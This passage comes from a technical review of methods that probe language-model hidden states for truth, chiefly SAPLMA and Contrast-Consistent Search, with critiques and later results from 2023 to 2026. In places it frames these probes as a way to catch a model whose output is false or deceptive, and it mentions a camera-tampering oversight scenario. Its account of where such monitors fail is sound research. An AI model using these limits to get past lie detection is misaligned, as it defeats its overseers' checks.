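They conclude that the network lacks the capacity to memorise its training data completely, and so must use real patterns. The claim about real patterns follows, but the claim about capacity probably doesn't. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even a single flat boundary can usually separate 5,000 scattered points with random labels. The network would probably have fitted the shuffled labels much better with longer training. The check supports the claim that five epochs are too few for the network to memorise much, so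 anyone who changes the training length or the network should repeat the check.

The check also can't identify which pattern the probe found. If every true statement in the dataset happened to mention a large country, real labels would again be easier to fit than shuffled ones. Results on held-out topics do give evidence about the pattern. Accuracy fell from 86.4% on the training statements to 71.0% on new topics, so a good part of what the network had learned did not carry over.

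### Sentences the model wrote itself

SAPLMA is meant to catch a model's own false statements, so Azaria and Mitchell also tested it on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. They gave OPT true statements that were not in the dataset and had it write the sentence after each one, always taking the most probable next token. They removed sentences that made no factual claim, which left 245. Three people checked each sentence by searching the web, and the majority decided its label. The checkers agreed on almost all the labels, and 48.6% of the sentences were labelled true.

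The probes trained on all six topics did much worse here. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. The probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, far more than were actually true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences, about 74, to find a better cut-off and tested it on the remaining 171 or so.

| Layer of OPT-6.7b | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC | New cut-off (average) | Accuracy at the new cut-off |
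|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.7% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 61.3% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 63.6% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 32 (last) | 61.9% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 70.5% |

The AUROC of 0.76 at layer 28 shows that the probe ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, and that much of its error came from the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy at that layer by nearly eight points without changing the probe.

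So choosing the threshold also requires labels, and they have to come from the kind of text the probe will be used on. For example, on 17 statements that Azaria and Mitchell picked as illustrations, the layer-28 probe classifies 16 correctly at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.88, the value that worked best on OPT's own sentences, it classifies only 12 correctly, because five true statements score below the threshold. Someone who knows roughly what share of the new sentences is true can instead set the threshold so that the same share scores above it, but finding that share usually takes some labelling too.

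The best layer also changed, from layer 20 on the held-out topics to layer 28 here, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation. They report that layer 28's lead over the other layers is statistically significant. But it beat layer 32 by only one or two sentences out of 171, and an accuracy of 71% on that many sentences has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Their significance test seems to be based on repeated training runs, so it would not cover the uncertainty from having so few sentences.

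Some of the labels are also disputable, even though the judges agreed on them. All three judges marked as false a sentence saying that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, but Azaria and Mitchell say this is true in winter. They suspect that the probe classifies any sentence that seems plausible as true, which would explain why it classified so many that way.

For comparison, GPT-4 classified 84.4% of the sentences correctly when Azaria and Mitchell asked it directly. Asking a stronger model was already the better method for someone who only wanted to catch errors. But GPT-4's answers depend on its own information, so they don't show what OPT represents.

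### Why sentence probability is a poor substitute

A language model assigns every sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A probe is still needed because this probability also depends on a sentence's length and wording. Every extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1, so long sentences get low probabilities even when they are true, and so do sentences with rare words. The examples below come from the 17 statements that Azaria and Mitchell scored with OPT.

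| Statement | Correct label | Sentence probability | Probe (layer 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | True | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| Humans don't need water | False | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | True | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| The Earth is flat | False | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | True | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.64 |
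| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | False | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | True | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

OPT gives the false statement about water a probability about 400,000 times as high as the true one, mainly because the false statement is shorter. "The Earth is flat" is also short, and people often write it, if only to deny it. The statement that Aniston is a female person is true, but so obvious that hardly anyone would write it. The probe scores the true statement higher than the false one in all three pairs.

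The probe makes one mistake among the 17, on "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player. The sentence's probability is also very low, so unfamiliar wording can affect the probe.

Probability predicts truth much better when the sentences have the same form. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probabilities LLaMA-2-70B assigned to simple statements placing a city in a country. When they inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the simple statements could therefore score well by detecting something close to probability. Mixing sentence forms in the training data makes that harder.

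### The comparison with CCS

Azaria and Mitchell argue that SAPLMA improves on CCS, which fits a probe to pairs of opposite statements without labels. They say CCS adds only about 4 points to the accuracy of asking a model directly, while SAPLMA adds nearly 20. They also say CCS needs training data from the same dataset as the test.

The figure of 4 points comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2%, and asking the models directly reached 67.2% after an adjustment that made them give both answers equally often. Without the adjustment, asking directly reached 62.8%, so CCS's gain would be 8.4 points. SAPLMA's gain of nearly 20 points is the difference between the 71% it reached on OPT and the 52% from asking OPT directly.

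The two gains can't be compared because the models, questions and baselines all differ. SAPLMA's gain looks large partly because OPT answered the questions so poorly. The final accuracies, both about 71%, can't be compared either, because the tasks were not equally hard.

The second claim conflicts with results that Burns and colleagues had already published. They trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on the others, and it usually transferred well. After training on Amazon product reviews alone, it averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset.

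A fair comparison would use the same models and data for both kinds of method. Burns and colleagues made one, but with logistic regression instead of SAPLMA. Logistic regression reached 83.7% on the same test questions, 12.5 points more than CCS. They treated this score as a ceiling because logistic regression used labels.

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of SAPLMA and CCS on four models and eight kinds of task. SAPLMA had the higher AUROC in 30 of the 32 combinations. The exceptions were scientific reasoning with Llama 3.1 8B and code generation with Qwen3-8B. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.81 and CCS 0.56. Azaria and Mitchell were therefore right that SAPLMA would usually score higher, though their own comparison could not have established this. SAPLMA was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test examples,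 so these results describe cases where suitable labels are available.

### SAPLMA in 2026

Researchers now use SAPLMA mainly as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported claims in a model's output. In a comparison of 16 methods by Li and colleagues, SAPLMA came close to the best on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a task where the model calls software tools, but only 0.67 on summaries.

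SAPLMA's advantage over asking the model has shrunk. On question answering, Qwen3-8B's judgement of its own answers reached an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.81 for SAPLMA. With Qwen3-14B, both methods reached 0.74. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that simple measures of the model's confidence in its output beat probes in every model above 410 million parameters. Much of the large gap between probing and prompting in 2023 was due to OPT.

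Probes can still extract information that a model fails to express, particularly about obscure facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each name appeared in the public training text of the OLMo 2 models. It adapted SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions by attaching each of the four choices to the question and selecting the one that the probe scored highest. For names that appeared only once, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of questions correctly, and the probe 76%.

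They also asked about events that happened after the models' release, keeping only questions that the models had always failed to answer when given no choices. The probe's accuracy dropped sharply, as it should if the probe detects what a model has learned. But on one set of current events it still chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The models can't have learned those facts in training, so the probe was probably responding in part to how plausible a choice sounded. This fits Azaria and Mitchell's suspicion about OPT's own sentences.

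They had tested SAPLMA only in English and only on statements that the model read separately. They warned that a hidden state in a long answer may mix information from correct and incorrect sentences, and proposed subtracting the hidden state after the previous sentence from the current one. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they trained probes on the individual steps of long written-out reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC fell from about 0.89 for early steps to about 0.82 for late ones. Instead of subtracting, they averaged the tokens within each step, with more weight on later tokens. This raised the AUROC over the whole reasoning to 0.88, compared with 0.83 for SAPLMA.

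Every new language model also needs a new probe, because hidden states in different models don't share a set of coordinates. According to *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detection across models, adapting a simple probe of this kind requires first mapping the hidden states of both models into a shared space. Researchers can reuse the labelled statements, but they have to train the probe and choose the layer and cut-off again.

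Papers also differ in what they mean by SAPLMA. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) correctly describes it as a small network that reads the last token's hidden state at one layer, but Marks and Tegmark list it under logistic regression, and *Detection Without Correction* cites it as a linear classifier. The version Li and colleagues tested has two hidden layers instead of three. By default, it reads the language model's last layer, which was the worst of the five layers in the original tests on held-out topics. A recent score for SAPLMA may therefore understate what the original procedure would achieve with a well-chosen layer.

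## Finding a truth direction without labels

SAPLMA needs a label for every training statement. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right when a yes-or-no question has a clear answer. It pairs every question with both answers and looks for a direction in the hidden states that puts the two versions on opposite sides. The method assumes that few properties other than truth behave like this.

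### Building the contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two versions of one input that give opposite answers, so exactly one is true. For "Are cats mammals?", x+ is the question followed by "Yes" and x− is the question followed by "No". Other opposite answers work too. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues added a question about the review's sentiment, followed by "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other.

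Building pairs in which exactly one answer is true can require labels. One dataset used to test CCS sorts short texts into 14 categories. The two-answer version pairs each text's correct category with a wrong one drawn at random, so building it required knowing the correct category. CCS was not given these labels, but someone with only unlabelled texts could not have built the same pairs.

CCS then runs both versions through the language model and saves the hidden state of the last token, by default from the last layer. The two hidden states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one is true and the other false. The ending is easy to detect, and a probe that detected only the ending would meet the logical condition perfectly, so CCS has to remove the ending's effect from the hidden states before searching for a truth direction.

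It does this by subtracting the average hidden state of the "Yes" versions from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" versions. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The ending sets the first to 5 or −5, and whether the version is true sets the second to 1 or −1.

| Input | Hidden state | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
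| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the subtraction, a probe with weights (1, 0) would assign a probability of 0.993 to every "Yes" version and 0.007 to every "No" version, whatever the question. The average is (5, 0) for the "Yes" group and (−5, 0) for the "No" group. Subtracting each group's average from its members leaves only the difference between true and false answers.

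The subtraction leaves truth intact here because "Yes" is right for half the questions. If "Yes" were right for all of them, the "Yes" average would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove truth along with the ending. If "Yes" were right for three questions in four, truth would average 0.5 among the "Yes" versions and −0.5 among the "No" versions. For those three questions, the subtraction would halve the distance between the true and false versions, from 2 to 1, and random variation could more easily hide the difference.

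Burns and colleagues gave every dataset equal numbers of each answer, which again required labels. Someone asking whether each plan for the diamond vault tampers with the camera would not know the right proportion of answers, and would hope that the answer is nearly always "No".

Burns et al. also computed new averages for every dataset and prompt wording, even when testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Used this way, CCS needs a batch of similarly worded questions, so it can't classify a single sentence on its own.

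### The loss

The probe is the one-line formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b), applied to each version separately. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The part in square brackets is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other part is the confidence term, which is small when at least one probability is close to zero. The table shows the loss for five pairs of outputs.

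| p(x+) and p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.9604 | 0.0001 | 0.9605 |

With the consistency term alone, 0.5 and 0.5 would score as well as 0.99 and 0.01, and a probe with every weight at zero would score perfectly. With the confidence term alone, a probe could score well by giving both versions probabilities near 0, as in the last row. Only a probe that puts one version near 1 and the other near 0 scores well on both terms.

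Training can settle on a poor solution, depending on the random weights it starts from. Burns and colleagues therefore trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

An output of 0.85 is not a reliable measure of the model's own confidence, because extreme outputs lower the loss whether or not the model is sure. Suppose a model leans only 60 to 40 towards "Yes", and a probe's outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. If we multiply w and b by about 11, the outputs become 0.99 and 0.01. The loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, and no answer changes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, nevertheless describes the probe's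 output as interpretable as the model's internal estimate of a proposition's truth.

Labels would discourage such extreme outputs. If only 60% of the statements with similar hidden states are true, a labelled probe that outputs 0.99 for all of them has a high loss because of the other 40%, and its loss is lowest at 0.6. CCS has no labels to check its outputs against, so they depend partly on how large the weights grew during training. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as future work. The averaging also hides information. If the probe contradicts itself by giving both a statement and its negation 0.99, the final answer is 0.5, the same as if it had given both 0.5.

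### Deciding which group is true

If we reverse the signs of w and b, every output p becomes 1 − p. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 turn into 0.01 and 0.99, and the loss stays the same. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without determining which group contains the true statements.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each test set both ways and reporting the better result. A probe whose raw answers matched 20% of the labels would count as 80% accurate. This uses only one bit of information from the test labels. For a probe that guesses at random on 400 questions, it raises the measured accuracy by only about two percentage points. The increase is much larger for a direction that happens to be related to truth, because the direction scores well whichever way it points.

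Fabien Roger measured the effect in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) by scoring untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. In his reply, Collin Burns pointed out that going from 75% to CCS's 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but 50% is clearly the wrong baseline for these scores.

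In the original paper, Burns and colleagues propose a way that could in principle identify the true group without labels. It uses two statements that CCS puts in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles". One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Whichever group CCS puts the "and" statement in is the false group. This requires the probe to work on compound sentences.

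When people know some of the answers, a simpler solution is to use a few labels. If a probe is 71% accurate, choosing which end of its direction means "true" from a single labelled question would go wrong 29% of the time. Taking the majority result from eleven labelled questions would reduce that to about 7%, provided the probe's errors are independent.

### Results on six models and ten datasets

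The ten datasets cover film and product reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, inference from a passage, story endings, factual questions and common sense. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. "Zero-shot" in the table means asking the model directly, without examples, and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. "Calibrated" means shifting the cut-off so that the model gives both answers equally often.

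| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's 4-point gain over calibrated zero-shot comes mostly from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points better. Across the other four models, the average gain is under 2 points. But CCS's accuracy varied about half as much when the prompt was reworded.

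CCS did worst on GPT-J, the only one of the six models built, like today's chat models, to write text one token at a time. Roger traced part of the problem to the last layer. When he added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer, while logistic regression was unaffected. Reading the hidden states eight layers earlier made CCS more robust. He speculates that the last layers keep only what helps predict the next token.

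CCS can work very well on Llama 2-7b, but not on every dataset. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) applied it to a middle layer of the model and reported 99% accuracy on statements about which country a city is in and 93% on Amazon reviews. On two harder datasets, one on causes and effects and one on inference, its accuracy was close to chance.

### The 12.5 points between CCS and labels

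Logistic regression used the same hidden states and test questions as CCS, so its lead of 12.5 points shows that the hidden states held information about the right answers that CCS did not extract. The lead ranged from under 8 points on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA to nearly 18 on RoBERTa.

Burns and colleagues scored both methods against the datasets' labels, but they trained only logistic regression to match those labels, whether or not the model agrees with them. The 12.5 points therefore don't measure the share of the model's beliefs that CCS misses. If a model represents the wrong answer as true on 10% of the questions, a perfect reading of its beliefs would score 90%, and a labelled probe that had learned where the model tends to go wrong could score higher.

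The labelled probes had at most 600 training questions per dataset, and more might have improved them, so 83.7% isn't a firm upper limit, though Burns and colleagues call it a ceiling.

### When the model's output goes wrong

CCS would be most useful when a model gives a false answer but its hidden states encode the true one. To create this situation, Burns and colleagues put seven absurd questions and answers before each real question. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, and another explained telescopes by beams from the eye. A model that continues in the same style should answer wrongly even if it has the right information.

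On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the result that most supports the idea of reading what a model holds internally instead of what it writes, but it has three weaknesses:

- UnifiedQA was the only model that the prefix misled much. None of the others lost as much as 3 points in zero-shot accuracy, and two improved, so their results can't show whether CCS resists being misled.
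- A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The model may have been thrown off by an unusual prompt, without imitating the falsehoods in it.
- CCS held up only in one part of the model. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The 83.8% comes from the encoder. With the decoder's hidden states, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot did.

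A separate test gives cleaner evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output. DeBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, so its output is not very informative when there is no blank to fill. Burns and colleagues gave a version of DeBERTa Amazon reviews without blanks and put the word "positive" or "negative" before each review, far from the last token. An adapted zero-shot method reached 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%.

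Neither test involves a model that is trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues point this out and say they knew of no suitable way to test for it at the time.

### Whether the direction carries over

Burns and colleagues reported that their probes transferred well between datasets, which is evidence that the probes weren't just picking up something peculiar to one dataset. They also trained a single probe on all ten datasets, and its accuracy averaged 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for separate probes. Roger repeated this comparison on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, and also found no significant loss in accuracy from using a single probe.

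So CCS finds something that the datasets have in common, but transfer is weaker evidence that this is truth. After conversion, all ten datasets consist of a text followed by a fitting or an unfitting answer, so a direction that tracked whether the answer suits the text would transfer just as well. Each test set is also scored with whichever of the two labellings gives the higher accuracy, so a probe that ranked true answers higher on reviews and lower on news topics would appear to have transferred perfectly.

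Soon after the paper, Burns wrote a forum post on how CCS could become part of a larger plan for aligning AI. Burns wrote that the results do not show that models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate a model's view from what a person would say. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in models of that time corresponded roughly to what a human would say is true, and nothing more.

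### Many directions and a poor fit

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only direction that works. He ran it once, then again with the new direction required to be at right angles to the old one, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% to 91% after he ruled out the first direction.

The 20 directions could all reflect a single notion of truth, as a simple case shows. Suppose every true statement has the hidden state (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers sorts the statements perfectly, so three directions at right angles to each other all give the same answers. The difference between the average true state and the average false state is (2, 2, 2), and removing all variation along that direction leaves no way to tell true statements from false ones. Roger found the same with real hidden states,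 where removing the difference of means brought both CCS and labelled probes down to about 50% accuracy.

Burns took this as a sign that there is effectively only one truth-like feature, which CCS locates imprecisely. That seems the better reading, though Roger did not check whether the 20 probes agree on individual questions. Either way, the CCS direction is a poor choice for experiments that change a model's hidden states, because much of the relevant information lies outside it.

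Roger also found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. This result is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the method. The trained probes had overfitted. They met the condition on the training pairs but not in general, and they often called both versions of a new question true or both false.

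Their accuracy could still be high. Suppose a probe outputs 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", and the right answer is "Yes". The loss is 0.89² + 0.9² = 1.60, eight times that of the constant guess. But the averaged answer is (0.99 + 0.1)/2 = 0.545, which counts as a correct "Yes". Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training set, since CCS needs no labels for them. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a probe that breaks the logical condition so often would still give correct answers.

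### How much the logical condition contributes

In the original CCS paper, Burns and colleagues also tried a method that uses no logical condition. They removed the group averages from the hidden states, then subtracted the hidden state of x− from that of x+ in every pair. Next, they looked for the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. The method splits the pairs into two groups according to which side of zero they fall on along this direction.

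The simpler method averaged 69.2% accuracy on the five models, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Guessing would give 50%, so the simpler method achieves about nine tenths of CCS's improvement over guessing. It did better than CCS on RoBERTa and much worse on T0. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 69.8%. Most of the performance therefore comes from building contrast pairs and subtracting the averages. After those steps, truth is often the largest remaining difference, and several standard methods can find it.

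EleutherAI, in a report on its own attempt to improve CCS, explained why the principal component does so well. Let A be the score that a direction gives to x+, and B the score it gives to x−. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Var measures how widely scores are spread and Cov is positive when two scores rise and fall together. The left side is what the method maximises. Var(A) and Var(B) are large when scores are far from zero, much as the confidence term demands. The last part is large when A is high wherever B is low, which is a form of consistency.

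With two questions, a direction that tracks truth might give A = 1 and B = −1 for the first question, and A = −1 and B = 1 for the second. The total is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the direction tracks the topic, which both versions of a question share, A and B are both 1 for the first question and both −1 for the second, so the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Subtracting within pairs cancels everything the two versions have in common.

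Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with only one of its two terms at a time. They used a slightly altered confidence term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. The table gives average accuracy over 30 random starts on Llama 2-7b.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
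| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

On these datasets, CCS can most easily do without the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation. The confidence term was meant to rule out answering 0.5 to everything, but it does more than that. Schouten and Bloem ruled out that solution by other means, fixing the length of w and discarding directions along which the training data do not vary, and the consistency term alone still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy.

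An output near 0 or 1 requires a large w·h. If w has a fixed length, w·h can be large only along directions in which hidden states vary a lot. The consistency term by itself favours directions along which hidden states hardly vary, because all outputs there are close to 0.5, so any two add up to about 1. The confidence term counters this by favouring large differences, which helps if truth is among the largest differences but otherwise hurts.

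Their results also show that the simpler method can't always replace CCS. The principal component matched CCS on all five datasets in the table when they read the hidden state at the answer word. At the full stop after the answer, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on cities, number comparisons and Amazon reviews, while CCS stayed above 90%. Truth was still represented there, but only as the second or fourth largest source of variation, and the consistency term helps in such cases.

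### Attempts to improve on CCS

EleutherAI's team also required a probe to give the same score to different wordings of a claim. It used models trained to make systematic errors in some contexts, fitting the probe on easy questions in truthful contexts and testing it on harder questions in untruthful ones. Averaged over all layers, the best version had an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the principal component and 0.63 for a difference of means fitted with labels. The negation-consistency term made these averages worse. The team described the project's empirical work as largely unsuccessful.

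Wen and colleagues' method, ICM, also uses logical consistency, but applies it to labels the model predicts rather than to its hidden states. With Llama 3 models, ICM did as well as training on correct labels at judging solutions to school maths problems. On questions about common misconceptions, it did as well with the 70-billion-parameter model but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter one.

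Schouten and Bloem still used hidden states, but dropped Var(A) and Var(B) from the formula above and kept only the part that measures whether the scores in a pair move in opposite directions. This let them calculate the best direction directly, without random starting weights. CCS can depend greatly on its starting weights. On one inference dataset, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts. The direct calculation matched CCS's accuracy wherever CCS was reliable and was within CCS's range elsewhere.

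The same calculation ranks all directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. If one direction ranks far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single property, though the ranking doesn't show whether that property is truth. One direction stood out on Amazon reviews, and two stood out on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the stronger COPA direction. In a question about a host who served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" was at the other. The direction sorted answers by whether something bad or good happened. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

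## How unsupervised methods find something other than truth

Methods without labels also find something other than truth in cases besides COPA. Farquhar and colleagues use proofs and experiments to explain how this happens.

### Any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It might record the right answer, whether the question has more than ten words, or the result of a coin toss. The first theorem is that some probe has zero CCS loss and gives exactly the answers in h. To construct it, set

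p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

and put these outputs into the formulas for the loss and the final answer:

1. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
2. The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}². Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller of the two numbers is 0, and so is the term.
3. The final answer is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The proof makes no use of truth.

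Suppose four questions have the right answers yes, no, yes and no. Someone adds "banana" to the end of both versions of the first two questions, and "shed" to both versions of the other two. The table gives the outputs p(x+) and p(x−) of two probes, one that follows the right answer and one that follows the added word.

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe | Word probe | Loss of each |
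|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are frogs amphibians? | Yes | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are frogs birds? | No | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The word probe gets only two of the four answers right, but its loss is as low as the truth probe's. Four questions allow 16 patterns of answers, and each pattern has its own zero-loss probe. A thousand questions allow about 10³⁰¹ patterns.

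The word probe outputs 1 for "Yes" with "banana" and for "No" with "shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. A probe that only detected "banana" would output 1 for both versions of the first question, because both end in that word, and the consistency term would penalise it.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem covers this case by showing that, for any probe and any other pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The new probe keeps the original outputs wherever they already give the desired answer, and replaces both outputs p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of the two outputs differs from 1 by 0.1 in either case, so the consistency term doesn't change. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but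 not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry and corrected it. With their version, the loss in this example is 0.02 both before and after.

### Which probe training finds

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but they do not show whether the one-line formula can express them or whether training would find them. The formula can probably fit almost any pattern on a few hundred training questions, but a random pattern would not carry over to new ones. Only a property that the model represents would carry over, so it matters which of these properties training picks.

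In the four-question example, suppose each hidden state consists of three numbers after CCS has subtracted the group averages. The first is 1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". The second is 3 for "Yes" with "banana" or "No" with "shed", and −3 for the other combinations. The third is 1 if the version is true and −1 if it is false.

| Question and added word | "Yes" version | "No" version |
|---|---|---|
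| Are cats mammals? (banana) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, −3, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? (banana) | (1, 3, −1) | (1, −3, 1) |
| Are frogs amphibians? (shed) | (−1, −3, 1) | (−1, 3, −1) |
| Are frogs birds? (shed) | (−1, −3, −1) | (−1, 3, 1) |

The subtraction can't remove the second number, because that number averages zero within the "Yes" versions and within the "No" versions. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads truth, giving outputs of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.07. A probe with weights (0, 1, 0) reads the added word, giving outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 and a loss of only 0.002. Larger weights would bring either loss close to zero, but for weights of a given size the word probe always has the lower loss. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, which would also favour the word probe.

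Schouten and Bloem measured this tendency to favour large differences on film reviews. When they trained with the confidence term alone, the directions they found had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction along which hidden states vary most. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have a similarity close to 0.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that combinations with no obvious use, such as "Yes" with "banana", have their own directions in a model's hidden states. The paper shows that these combinations can mislead CCS even though the added word is the same in both versions of a pair.

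### Bananas, Alice and the professor

Farquhar and colleagues tested three language models: DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Google's T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS, the principal-component method, and k-means, a standard clustering method, on each model. They used 50 random starts per method and reported all of them.

The first experiment used Chinchilla and film reviews, with "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods sorted positive from negative reviews well without these words, but accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50% when they were added. The principal component and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The added words had less effect when the task was to choose the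 topic of a text, because the right answer produced larger differences than the added word did. They also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, though some of its CCS probes still learned the added word.

The second experiment used a more realistic distractor, someone's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took about five on T5-FLAN-XXL.

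Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in the answer matches the word in Alice's opinion, so the methods may not have read anything like Alice's belief.

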